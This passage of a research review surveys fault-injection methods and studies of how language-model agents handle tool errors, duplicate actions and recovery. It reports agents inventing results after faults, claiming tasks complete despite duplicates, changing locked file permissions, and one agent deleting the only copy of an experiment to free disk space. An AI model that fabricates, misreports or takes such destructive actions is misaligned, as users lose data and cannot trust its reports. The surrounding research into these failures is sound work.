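CSnake's approach produces many false alarms. It reported 121 groups of suspected loops, and the researchers judged only 17 to be real, including two duplicates. Many of the others were ordinary competition for resources, such as heavy reading and writing at the same time. When the researchers allowed at most one injected delay per loop, they had 54 groups to check and still found 16 of the 17. Because CSnake infers each loop from separate runs without reproducing the whole loop in a single run, the ten loops that developers have not confirmed are less certain than bugs observed directly.

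CSnake shows that several separate single-fault experiments can reveal what one experiment would miss. Qian and colleagues use "fault" and "error" interchangeably, but the later steps in their loops are consequences of the first. Their results therefore don't establish that a second fault is necessary, or show what happens when a second, unrelated fault occurs during recovery.

One of their HDFS bugs shows how much the result of injecting a fault depends on the test. When a data node fails to deliver a report of its recent changes, it retries with its next regular signal to the name node, even if the operator has set a longer interval between reports. A single exception exposed this early retry, but only in the one test that set an interval. That test had eight blocks, too few to overload anything. The delays that could start a loop appeared in a different test, which had more than 5,000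 blocks.

The methods therefore suit different problems:

| Method | Handler defect | Second fault | Harmful retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirator or code review | Good for simple mistakes | Unsuitable | May spot a missing limit or pause |
| Test built backwards from a handler | Good, if the tester can reach the handler | Possible, if the tester sets up the state the first fault would leave | Possible, if the test lets the first attempt take effect |
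| LFI | Good for unchecked errors and some faulty cleanup | Possible with rules written by hand | Poor for duplicates, because the failed call never runs |
| FATE or PreFail | Good, but needs many runs | Best suited | Only if the oracle checks for duplicates or overload |
| Lineage-driven injection | Good if the defect spoils the outcome it traces | Good where a backup hides the first fault | Only if the definition of success rules out duplicates |
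| CrashTuner | Good for badly timed crashes | Not its purpose | Not its purpose |
| Stoica and colleagues' retry tool | Good for retry code | Not its purpose | Good for endless or hurried retries, poor for duplicates |
| CSnake | Finds defects that form part of a loop | Not its purpose | Best suited to retries that feed an overload |

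## How do language-model agents respond to a single fault?

Agents usually react when a fault returns an error message, but when it returns a plausible wrong result, they often accept it, and some then give an invented answer. The harness also affects the response because it determines which errors the model sees and in what form. Most of the evidence is from 2026, and much of it is from small or mid-sized models.

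### Two handlers

When a tool call fails, the harness responds before the model does. It can retry the call, pass the error on to the model, reword it or drop it. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) lists several handlers that developers can already use. Google's Agent Development Kit has a plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times and prompts the model to reflect on the error. The OpenAI Agents SDK turns a tool's exception into a message for the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets developers add their own text after a failed call. Woo and colleagues found no controlled evaluation of any of these handlers.

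The model then has to handle any errors the harness passes on. Suppose an agent is uploading the accounting firm's ledger. If the network drops for a moment, the model should usually try again if repeating the upload is safe. If the upload fails because the file name is empty, the model should correct the call. If the storage company refuses access, the model should stop and tell the accountant. The right response to some other errors, such as a missing file, depends on the task.

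### The same error in a different place

A model reads a conversation divided into turns from the user, the model itself and tools. Woo and colleagues kept the failed call the same and changed how the conversation presented it. In their first study, they gave six open models 60 invented scenarios with tools that only read data. Repeating the call was the right action after a temporary failure, but when the error stayed in the tool's turn, five of the six models did so in only 0% to 37% of cases. When the researchers moved the error into a note in the user's turn, the same five models chose the right action almost every time.

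This version of the note replaced the failed call in the conversation. With the call gone, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, kept calling the tool after errors that no retry could fix. Adding the sentence "Do not call any tool again" made no difference, and the model stopped in 0 of 60 cases. It stopped in 59 of 60 when the researchers kept the failed exchange and added a new user turn after it. The larger Llama-3.3-70B stopped after such errors in 95% of cases when the conversation was left unchanged, in 2% when the note replaced the failed call, and in 100% when the failed call stayed and the note followed in a new turn.

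Woo and colleagues also took 30 points from real coding sessions and injected three kinds of error at each. With the note in a new turn, one model's share of correct actions rose from about 21% to 56%, and another's from about 23% to 58%. Part of this gain came from advice in the note, such as that retrying the same call should succeed, so the experiment partly measured whether models follow advice. But placement also mattered, since four of the six models in the first study did better with the advice in the user's turn than with the same advice in the tool's turn.

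A real harness also has to work out which advice to give. Woo and colleagues wrote rules that infer the kind of error from its text and tested them on ToolMaze, a benchmark that injects tool faults. The rules gave the right advice for only 29.8% of the explicit errors, the wrong advice for 3.9%, and none for the rest. They still raised success on explicit errors by 14 percentage points for smaller models and 10 for larger ones. A harness that was given the kind of every injected fault raised success by a further 17 to 19 points. The software that runs the tool often has this information, so making the model infer it from an error message seems wasteful.

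In a small test with the coding agent Qwen Code, a data service refused access. Without the note, the agent wrote a results file in 33% of runs with one model and 50% with another, even though it had received no data. With the note, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no file. The exact percentages are unreliable because there were only six tasks, but the harness can clearly lead an agent to report a fault instead of inventing a result.

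A recovery rate is therefore a property of the model and its harness together. It is unclear how far this holds for the strongest commercial models, because Woo and colleagues tested only open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and always had them choose the most likely next word.

### Wrong results that look right

Rewording error messages can't help when a tool fails without returning one. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) compared explicit and silent faults in 24 tasks from an established benchmark, involving files, share trading, travel bookings and similar systems. The study tested two models from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families: a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking at length before it acts, and one that does not.

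Kraishan injected one fault per trial, usually early in the task. The median fault occurred at step 3, while the benchmark's own solutions took a median of seven calls. Three of the four kinds of fault produced an error message: a timeout, a tool that had disappeared, and a renamed parameter. In the fourth, the tool silently returned a value of the right type with the wrong content, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list missing one item. Another language model then read the call, its result and the agent's next message, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. This judge had no information about whether there had been a fault. It agreed with Kraishan's own coding in 86% of the 92 trials that both assessed.

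| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 936 | 91.3% | 88.3% to 94.1% |
| Plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% | 45.7% to 71.2% |
| Correct value | 306 | 26.8% | 17.8% to 36.5% |

The last row matters because agents sometimes report a problem when nothing is wrong. If their false-alarm rate is the same whether or not a value is correct, they actually detected about 44% of the wrong values (32.0 of the 73.2 points left after subtracting false alarms) and 88% of the explicit errors. The rates for the three explicit faults were within a point of one another, although the faults call for different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents watch for error messages and pay less attention to content.

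A tester who checked only the final state of the files and accounts would have missed most of this. After a silent fault, the final state matched that of a fault-free run in 60.4% of trials, compared with 63.3% for two fault-free runs of the same task. For example, an agent that reads a wrong balance and repeats it to the user leaves the account unchanged. Of the four faults, only the missing tool clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9%.

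When Kraishan instructed the two Claude models to check their results, their detection of silent faults did not improve, going from 60.6% to 59.6%. The test covered one wording and two models, so a better instruction may exist. A harness can also check results itself and attach a warning, which makes a silent fault explicit. Woo and colleagues cite an experiment in which such warnings raised success on ToolMaze from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models.

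ToolMaze gives similar results. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that recovery was 37.15% lower under silent faults than under explicit ones, and that fault tolerance improved 3.66 times more slowly with model size than general task performance. Larger models should therefore handle faults better, but by less than their gains in general performance would suggest.

Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* (2026) is a broader benchmark that injects faults into scheduling, travel booking, customer support and online shopping. It shows that success on a single attempt overestimates an agent's reliability by 20% to 40%, and that simpler agent designs do better under stress. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) notes that ReliabilityBench covers only two models and short tasks. Woo and colleagues mention another tool, AgentChaos, whose faults lowered single-attempt success by up to 50 points. Those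 faults affect the connection between the harness and the model, so the figure isn't comparable with results for broken tools.

### Invented answers

An agent's actions after it misses a fault can matter more than the miss. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four models 30 tasks with real files, databases, a local web server and a command shell. Each task had a known answer that the agent could also reach without the broken tool. They injected nine types of fault in 2,100 runs and sorted the final answers into three groups: correct, invented (the agent stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact) and honest failure (the agent said that it could not get the data, or gave no result).

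Timeouts, network errors and locked databases were temporary faults, and each retry had a 50% chance of success. An agent that retried up to three times would get past the fault 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³), while one that retried only once would fail half the time. The other six types of fault never cleared, so the agent had to find another route or report the problem. A failed retry here is another error from the same fault, not a second fault.

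| Injected fault | Effect of a retry | Correct | Invented | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | Still partial | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | Same damage | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | Fails again | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | Works half the time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Works half the time | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | Fails again | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
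| Program exits with an error | Fails again | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | Fails again | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | Works half the time | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Agents did about as well when a file or page was permanently missing as when they hit a network error that might clear. Partial results led to invented answers more often than any other fault. In one run, a truncated read returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. The measured rate of invented answers for this fault was 38.3%, but the true rate is probably higher, because in more than a quarter of the runs where the fault occurred, the tool's output was of a kind that the fault could not shorten.

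Llama-3.1-8B gave a correct answer in 18.9% of its faulted runs, Llama-3.1-70B in 33.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 62.9% and DeepSeek-V4 in 67.6%. Kaynar and colleagues do not adjust these rates for how often each model solves the tasks when nothing fails, so the lowest rates may partly reflect tasks the model could not solve even without a fault. DeepSeek-V4 invented an answer in 5.5% of its runs, and the other models did so in 18.7% to 25.9% of theirs. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but invented answers more than three times as often, a more worrying difference that a developer would miss by comparing only their success rates.

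Kaynar and colleagues argue that agents invent answers because they accept bad data the first time they see it, not because they have failed repeatedly. They note that agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times invented answers in 7.0% of runs, against 20.7% for agents that retried once or not at all. This comparison is weak because a partial result doesn't look like a failure, so nearly every run with one falls into the second group automatically.

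Their other experiment is more convincing because they broke the same call in the same tasks and changed only what it returned. Agents invented answers in 35.2% of runs when the call returned a partial result, 19.8% when it returned an empty one and 16.0% when it returned a refusal.

An instruction never to make up data lowered the overall rate of invented answers from 17.3% to 13.7% but did not help with partial results, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent that treats partial data as complete does not detect that it is making anything up. Adding a stronger model to monitor the agent and code to check the final answer against the tools' output cut invented answers to 10.8% overall and raised correct ones from 45.6% to 56.3%. With partial results, invented answers fell only to 32.1%. The monitor started only after an error appeared, and a total computed from half the rows would pass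 the code check because it matches those rows.

The two studies seem to disagree about reasoning, but they tested different things and may both be right. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped the models from writing out any reasoning, invented answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Kraishan instead told every model to work step by step and tested what a separate thinking phase added. The reasoning models treated faults as problems 9.3 points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, although they changed their next action more often and recovered equally well. Kraishan's measure, however, misses problems that an agent noticed but didn't mention.

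Agents almost never got past permission errors, because the test environment stopped them from changing a file's permissions. When the researchers lifted this restriction, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers after a permission error rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Changing the permissions is a good recovery if they were set by mistake, but if someone had locked the file on purpose, the agent would have overridden a security control, and an oracle that checked only the final answer would have counted this as a success.

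Neither Kraishan nor Kaynar and colleagues tested the strongest models available when they published. Newer models may catch more silent faults, but we can't estimate how many more from these experiments.

### A fault inside the model

A fault can also damage the model, which is half of the error handler. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) imitated memory errors in the chips that run the model. In each faulted run, they flipped two bits in one of the billions of numbers that make up the model. The number stayed wrong for the whole run, while the tools and the harness worked normally.

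Some damaged models wrote malformed tool calls, for example with the wrong parameters. When this happened, the agent still finished the user's task correctly in 24.4% of runs with Qwen3.6-27B, 25.9% with Qwen3.8-27B and 3.3% with Granite4.1-30B. It recovered either by noticing that nothing had changed and calling the tool again, or by comparing its call with the tool's description. These rates look less poor given that the undamaged Qwen3.6-27B completed only 56% of its tasks in a related test on the same benchmark.

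Other damaged models repeated a single word fragment until they reached the length limit. No agent recovered from this, partly because the harness treated a turn without a valid action as a lack of progress and ended the run. Some of these runs might have recovered if the harness had discarded the bad turn and prompted the model again, although the model would still have contained the same damaged number.

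### Actions that may already have happened

Most of these experiments either used tools that only read data or didn't include a check for repeated actions. Retrying is riskier when a tool changes something, because an agent that doesn't receive confirmation of a ledger upload may upload the ledger again.

A careful agent would look in the remote folder first, but Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) point out in *RetryBench* that "not found" has three possible explanations. The table applies each explanation to the ledger and gives the final number of copies.

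| What happened to the first upload | Agent resends with the same idempotency key | Agent resends with a new key or none | Agent does not resend |
|---|---|---|---|
| It failed for good | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| It is still on its way | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| It arrived, but the folder listing is out of date | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Since the agent can't tell the rows apart, Liu and colleagues accept a retry as justified only if the service guarantees that a repeat with the same key has no further effect, or if the agent has proof that the first attempt ended without an effect and cannot take effect later. An agent that resends without either can end up with one copy only by luck.

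In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured how often agents get this wrong. Li built six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, and ran nine models through 25,930 episodes. Li used a hidden record of every action to see what had really happened. The task instructions were to do everything exactly once.

| Injected fault | What the agent saw | Duplicates, six strongest models |
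|---|---|---|
| The action took effect but the confirmation got lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| The action took effect but the service reported an internal error | Server error | 8% |
| The action took effect 90 seconds later | Timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% |

The strongest models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, nearly always handled a lost confirmation well because they checked whether the first request had gone through before resending it. Two weaker models created duplicates in 18% of those cases. This check fails when the first request is still on its way, because the agent finds nothing and resends. When the network delivers a request twice, the agent receives only a success response, so it has no reason to check.

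Li proves that an agent can't solve the delayed case by checking more carefully. Suppose the agent always resends a vanished ledger within ten minutes. If the first upload is instead delayed by more than ten minutes, every check in that time returns the same result as if it had vanished, so the agent resends the ledger and two copies arrive. Waiting helps only if the service guarantees a maximum delay. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking achieved the correct result in 99% of episodes. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, even waiting an hour raised the success rate only to 84%.

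Idempotency keys worked much better. When Li let every action accept one, four models attached keys in 98% of episodes without further prompting. Duplicates fell from 61% to 9% for delayed actions and from 74% to 7% for double deliveries. None of the 432 retries of a delayed action that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key and from the two that changed the key for the retry, one of them by adding "-retry1" to the end.

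The harness should therefore handle keys. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), Mansoor, Phadke and Rana compute a key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a rounded time. The harness would have to store this key and reuse it, because a key recomputed later could be different.

Models can also mishandle a key that the harness gives them. Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an invalid one. When they labelled the invalid key "Alternative key string", the model retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 cases. When they labelled it "Candidate recovery key", the model retried with the valid key in only 10 of 40 cases, used the invalid key in 11, and left the problem unresolved in 19. Two related models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. The second label strongly suggests using the invalid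 key, so this isn't a fair measure of everyday reliability, but a log or an earlier example could easily contain a similarly misleading label.

### When one handler undermines the other

Harness code can do harm by retrying failed calls without telling the model. Li added a common kind of automatic retry, which repeats a failed call up to three times, and the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Whenever a confirmation was lost, the harness repeated the action before the model could check whether it had already happened.

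By contrast, three commercial harnesses and a minimal one gave nearly the same results with the same models, with duplicates in 26% to 30% of episodes. This seems to conflict with the large effects Woo and colleagues found. The results probably differ because all four harnesses let the model see the error, and strong models check after a timeout however the error is worded. Li also gave all the harnesses the same extra instructions, which would have made them more alike.

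Promising the model a safeguard can also increase errors. In another test, Li's harness sent the model a message saying that it would check before any identical retry. GPT-6 Sol then left the checking to the harness and asked a human for help in 3% of episodes with a delayed action, down from 12%. The harness couldn't detect delayed requests either, and duplicates rose from 50% to 71%.

Agents also did better with no way to look up past actions than with a misleading one. The six strongest models created duplicates in 13% of episodes without a lookup and in about 30% with one. When they had no lookup, they usually asked the human operator. The operator in Li's simulation always knew the answer, but a real accountant might not.

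The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, so users would rarely learn of the damage. Duplicates may also be more common in ordinary use than in Li's tests, because Li's prompt asked for every action to happen exactly once and users rarely ask for that. When Li removed that instruction, duplicates of delayed actions rose from 58% to 71% across six models.

### Preventing a duplicate does not settle what happened

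On its own, a harness can prevent duplicate actions and still fail to determine whether an action took place. Xu (2026) tested this in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, by recording 96 responses from two models and replaying them through different versions of a harness. No model ran during the fault trials, so the results cover only the harness's part in error handling.

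The full version records each action before sending it, gives it a permanent identity that the target system recognises, and after a crash checks the target to see whether the action took effect, a step Xu calls reconciliation. The simpler versions do none of this. In some trials, Xu crashed the harness after an action had taken effect but before the harness had recorded that it had. In others, Xu delivered the same request twice. The full version repeated 0 of 200 actions, and each of the simpler ones repeated 117.

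Xu then switched off only reconciliation. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 crashes the harness could not determine whether the action had happened. With reconciliation, it could do so every time. In the ledger example, a harness without reconciliation would still avoid storing a second copy, but it could not confirm to the accountant that the first was there.

The 117 repeats are not very surprising, because the simpler versions had no protection against them. In a later test with lost or delayed responses, these versions repeated every alert and every ticket update, but never a change to a case's status, because the target system accepted that change only if the case still had its old status. Xu built all the versions and the target system, and the 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems reused only 24 cases. The results show that the mechanisms work as designed in one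 controlled setting, but they don't show how often real agents would need them.

The added safety also slowed the harness, so the full version handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. The full version also marked an action as finished only after saving evidence of the result. When Xu made that save fail, the harness left 75 of 100 actions unresolved.

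## Does the finding about distributed systems apply to agents?

The 2014 finding probably applies to the harness, which is ordinary software with error handlers. Whether it applies to the model is less clear, because nobody writes a model's response to an error in advance, as programmers do with a handler. Some models do make more mistakes once the conversation contains mistakes. Several teams have traced agents' failures back to a first error, but none of them counted how many severe failures began with a mishandled error.

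### Familiar defects in the harness

*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 255 user-reported bugs in four open-source projects. Two of the projects, Codex and Gemini-CLI, are coding agents, and developers use the other two, LangChain and CrewAI, to build their own agents. Each bug appeared only when the model behaved in a particular way and the harness handled that behaviour badly.

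Some of the bugs resemble those in the 2014 study. In Codex, a shell command started a second process and then timed out. The harness killed the command but not the second process, which kept the output channel open. The agent hung because the harness was still waiting for the output to end. In Gemini-CLI, the model sometimes returned an empty response. The harness then silently dropped the user's latest prompt and continued, much as HBase continued after its handler logged a failed region split.

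The same model behaviour can have different results in different harnesses. Models often called a real tool with an argument that the harness couldn't use. In LangChain, 11 of the 12 bugs of this kind were crashes. Gemini-CLI often returns the error to the model so it can try again, and 13 of its 29 such bugs were retry loops. In CrewAI, five of the seven showed the user a raw error message. A tester can check these error handlers without a model, as Yuan and colleagues recommend, by feeding the harness an empty response or a bad argument.

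We can't determine from these reports what share of severe failures the harness causes. Chen and colleagues did not grade the bugs by severity, and they excluded 2,782 of the 3,037 reports they read because the bug didn't depend on a particular response from the model. The excluded reports would include many ordinary handler defects, such as a badly handled network error. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) classifies 26,174 of about 57,780 development records from 30 agent systems as related to the harness, but these include routine changes and release notes as well as defects.

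### Why models might share the weakness

Error handlers often fail because they rarely run. A model may similarly have had little practice at recovery if most of its training examples show tasks that go well. In a related and long-known problem called *exposure bias*, a model learns to predict the next word of other people's text, but in use it has to continue from its own output, including its mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, mention a 2015 proposal to reduce this bias with reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the results of its own attempts. Developers now train many agents this way, so recovery may no longer be rare in training, but it is hard to tell without knowing how often the training included failed tool calls.

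Sinha and colleagues also tested whether earlier mistakes cause later ones. They gave models a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have a 50% chance of completing about 69 turns without a mistake (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.99).

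The researchers then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Even very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were almost perfect after a correct history, did worse after a faulty one. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*, and suggest that models do it because they tend to continue whatever pattern is in their context.

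Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. They also didn't refer back to their earlier answers, which may have helped. An agent can't always ignore its earlier steps, since it may need to know which files it has already sent.

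This experiment is only partly about error handling, because nothing told the models that an earlier answer was wrong. It also used a deliberately simple task. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication in 2026, but several related results have appeared.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a multiple-choice test in which more than 75% of models' wrong answers repeated a mistake already in the conversation. The researchers had chosen those mistakes at random, so the models weren't just repeating mistakes they tend to make anyway. Some repetition would still happen by chance, especially when the conversation contained most of the wrong options.

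*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) came closer to an agent's situation by using tool calls that failed with an error message. Gumaan compared how likely six small models were to write a particular call before and after the conversation recorded that it had failed. Among four possible calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, 83% of the effect remained, so the main cause was the text of the call itself, which the models tended to copy.

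Gumaan removed 76% of the effect by replacing the failed call with a description of what went wrong. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because the model then received the same conversation that had led to the mistake. The largest model tested had 1.7 billion parameters, and copying weakened as model size increased, so the effect may be small in the larger models that most people use as agents.

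In *Why Retrying Fails*, Yang (2026) argues for clearing the conversation before a retry. On a set of real programming tasks, agents solved 81.2% within three attempts, whereas the expected figure was 98.6% if the attempts were independent. Yang explains the gap with a model in which a failed attempt makes each later step 7.1 times as likely to go wrong. But an agent without this effect would produce almost the same figures (81.0% and 98.6%) if it could never solve 19% of the tasks and had a 94% chance of solving each of the others on each attempt.

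### Why models might differ

A defective handler does the same thing every time until somebody patches it, but a model's response to an error can change without any change to the model. In the experiments in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026), agents stopped without fixing the problem in at least 89% of trials when a tool reported only that a permission was missing. When the message also named the login tool, they recovered in 53% of trials.

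This variation makes a bad response less damaging on average. If a harness deletes the accounting firm's ledger after every timeout, the firm will lose 1,000 ledgers in 1,000 timeouts. If a model deletes the ledger after 2% of timeouts, the firm will lose about 20, but a single test has a 98% chance of missing the problem.

Developers may also find that changing the harness doesn't help. One user complained that Codex overwrote changes to a file without permission, and suggested that the harness check the file's version first. According to Chen and colleagues, an OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level."

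Improvisation can help an agent recover, but it can also do damage that a simple handler would not. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project. It deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and then finished the build. The benchmark scored the run as solved. A handler that only logged the error would not have deleted the experiment. This is very close to the pattern in the 2014 study, because the agent received a clear error that it could have survived, and its response caused a much worse problem.

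The strongest reason to doubt that the finding applies directly to agents is that they often don't notice the fault and accept a plausible wrong result. In the 2014 sample, developers had failed to check for the error in only one case, so the 92% mostly describes what software does after it detects a problem. Silent errors were the largest group in Chen and colleagues' sample, with 108 of 255 bugs. If many severe agent failures begin silently, mishandled error messages will cause less than 92% of them, even if agents handle those messages worse than the 2014 systems did.

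### Tracing failed runs back to the first error

*AgentDebug* introduces AgentErrorBench, a collection of failed runs in which annotators identified the root-cause error. According to the project's code repository, ulab-uiuc's *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures*, the collection has 100 runs from simulated household tasks, 50 from general assistant tasks and 50 from simulated shopping. When agents received feedback on the root cause, their success rate rose by 26% in relative terms, which suggests that agents can recover from some of these errors.

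Sinha and colleagues reread the annotations, looking for runs in which the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimated that 48% of the household failures, 20% of the assistant failures and 33% of the shopping failures resembled self-conditioning, or about 37% of the 200 failures overall. This is weaker evidence than their experiment, because an agent may also repeat a mistake when the task is too hard for it.

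AgentErrorBench does not clearly separate the first error from the response to it. For example, one of its labels is for an agent that notices a failure but blames the wrong cause. That is a poor response to an earlier problem, but it is in the same set of labels as original mistakes.

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, marked every failure in 170 unsuccessful runs, then chose the earliest one in each run from which the agent did not recover. This was a misreading of a tool's output in about 31% of the runs and a connection problem with a tool in about 5% (both calculated from percentages for four groups of runs). These figures don't show how often agents mishandled errors, because a misread output may not have been an error message, and the label for connection problems doesn't show whether the agent responded badly. *Aegis* (2025) classifies 142 failed runs by their first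 unsuccessful subtask and leaves out errors that the agent corrected itself, so it can't be used to compare good and bad recoveries.

*AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) proposes one label for failure to recover and another for the consequences, such as a privacy leak. Mazaheri and Mazaheri say that AgentRx already has a category for recovery failure, but Barke and colleagues' own list doesn't include one. The proposed labels would help, but they were tried only on short traces written by a language model. The proposal also allows only one main source of error per run, so an annotator would have to choose between a wrong argument and the poor recovery that followed it.

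*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined when each stage of failure occurred in 1,184 failed runs of coding agents. By step 7, half of the runs had reached the decisive error. By about step 12, half had passed the point after which the agent never recovered, and by about step 16, half had shown the first visible sign of trouble. In many runs, therefore, the agent may have had no signalled error to handle while it could still recover.

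*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates these points by continuing a run many times from different steps. The point of no return came a median of six steps after the decisive step, similar to Zhao and colleagues' result. An explicit sign of failure appeared in 40 of the 47 runs, but some of these signs may have come too late to help.

Rahman and colleagues most clearly separate an agent's first mistake from its response to that mistake. In 2,518 runs, annotators marked the agent's first mistake, and the researchers checked whether the agent still completed the task. It did in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one, though hard tasks would produce clusters of mistakes even if one mistake didn't cause another.

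However, the annotators judged only the agent's decisions, not what the tools returned. In the run with the full disk, the first mistake would be the deletion, and the label would not show that an error message had prompted it. An agent's "first mistake" can therefore be either a mistake that no earlier error prompted or a mishandled error, and a comparison with the 2014 study needs to distinguish the two.

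Two other sources examine how agents respond to errors. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) tests agents with unreliable tools and sorts the failed runs by what happened after the first tool error. In 48.6%, the agent kept calling tools without recovering, and in 26.7% it gave up early. *Wink* (2026) studies coding agents that received an automatic correction. Among those that still failed to recover, 37% had ignored the correction. Both samples consist of runs in which something had already gone wrong, so they can't show how often severe failures begin with an error.

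### What an equivalent of the 92% would require

An equivalent figure for agents would require a sample of severe agent failures, preferably from real use. Defining a severe failure as one that affects "all or most users" works poorly for an agent that serves one person, so irreversible loss of data or money might be a better definition. Reviewers would have to answer four questions about each failure.

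| Question | How Yuan and colleagues answered it | What could help with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Did an explicit error come first? | They read logs, discussions and code | Complete records of tool results, including errors that the harness hid from the model |
| Was the error survivable? | They judged whether correct handling would have prevented the failure | Continuing the run from that point many times |
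| Was the response wrong? | They examined the handler and the patch | Separate labels for the error and the response |
| Which part responded wrongly? | They examined only ordinary software | Separate labels for the harness and the model |

They would also need a sample of milder failures. Without one, a high percentage might only mean that agents run into error messages in most long tasks.

None of the studies described here contains such a count, and none began with a sample of severe failures. Barke and colleagues' data would be practical for trying the method, because they list every failure in each run in order, with a description. Someone could review the 170 runs and mark which failures followed an explicit tool error. That would give a share of all failed runs, but not of severe ones, since most of the runs come from benchmark tasks in which a failure does no real damage.

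## How can a second fault be injected while an agent is recovering?

No published experiment seems to have deliberately injected a second fault while an agent was recovering from the first. Existing tools can do most of what such a test requires. They can make a chosen tool call fail, save an agent's state partway through a task, and resume from that state several times. Deciding when recovery has begun is harder, because agents behave differently from one run to the next even when nothing goes wrong.

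### Faults that strike recovery by chance

In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Babu and Agrawal (2026) give every eligible tool step the same chance of a fault, between 0% and 50%. They compute the seed for each random draw (the starting value that makes it repeatable) from the task, the trial, the step and the recovery attempt, among other things, so a retry gets a fresh draw. At a 20% fault rate, one step in five has a fault and one retry in five has another, so about 4% of steps have two faults in a row.

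Babu and Agrawal compare ways of organising recovery, using fixed rules in place of the model in their main tests. A "self-healing" harness, which identifies the kind of error before choosing a response, completed 98.8% of tasks, and one that only retried completed 94.5%. Both averages mix runs with no fault, one fault and several. They also report results by fault rate, type of task and kind of fault, but not separately for runs in which a fault occurred during recovery. The seed that generates the faults also includes the method's name, so two methods may meet different faults on the same task, even though Babu and Agrawal describe the schedules as matched.

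Other injectors work with real models. *MCP-Injector*, from *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), sits between the agent and its tools and produces permanent, transient or intermittent faults on a repeatable schedule. An intermittent fault can recur while the agent is still handling its first occurrence, though that is one fault causing several errors. Gaia2, a benchmark that Woo and colleagues mention, gives each tool its own chance of failing.

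In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) come closest to injecting a deliberate second fault. They argue that purely random faults make it hard to tell skill from luck, because an agent that retries everything looks robust if the fault happens to clear, and an agent that responds sensibly looks bad if the fault persists. They therefore decide in advance what each run will require. In one scenario, the original tool stays usable and retrying can work. In another, they block one of several equivalent tools for the whole run, so the agent may have to switch. In a third, they block every route, and the agent should stop and ask for help.

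Each call to a tool that isn't blocked still has a 40% chance of failing at random. An agent that switches to a substitute therefore has a 40% chance that its first call there fails too, and a 16% chance that the first two both fail. After two random failures in a row, the tool's next call always succeeds. Each run can have at most five random faults.

Bench2Robust makes second faults common, but they occur by chance. The agent may start with the tool that isn't blocked, and then the block has no effect. Pass rates fell in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 percentage points. These rates average over runs where the substitute worked and runs where it failed, so they can't show how much of the drop came from faults during recovery.

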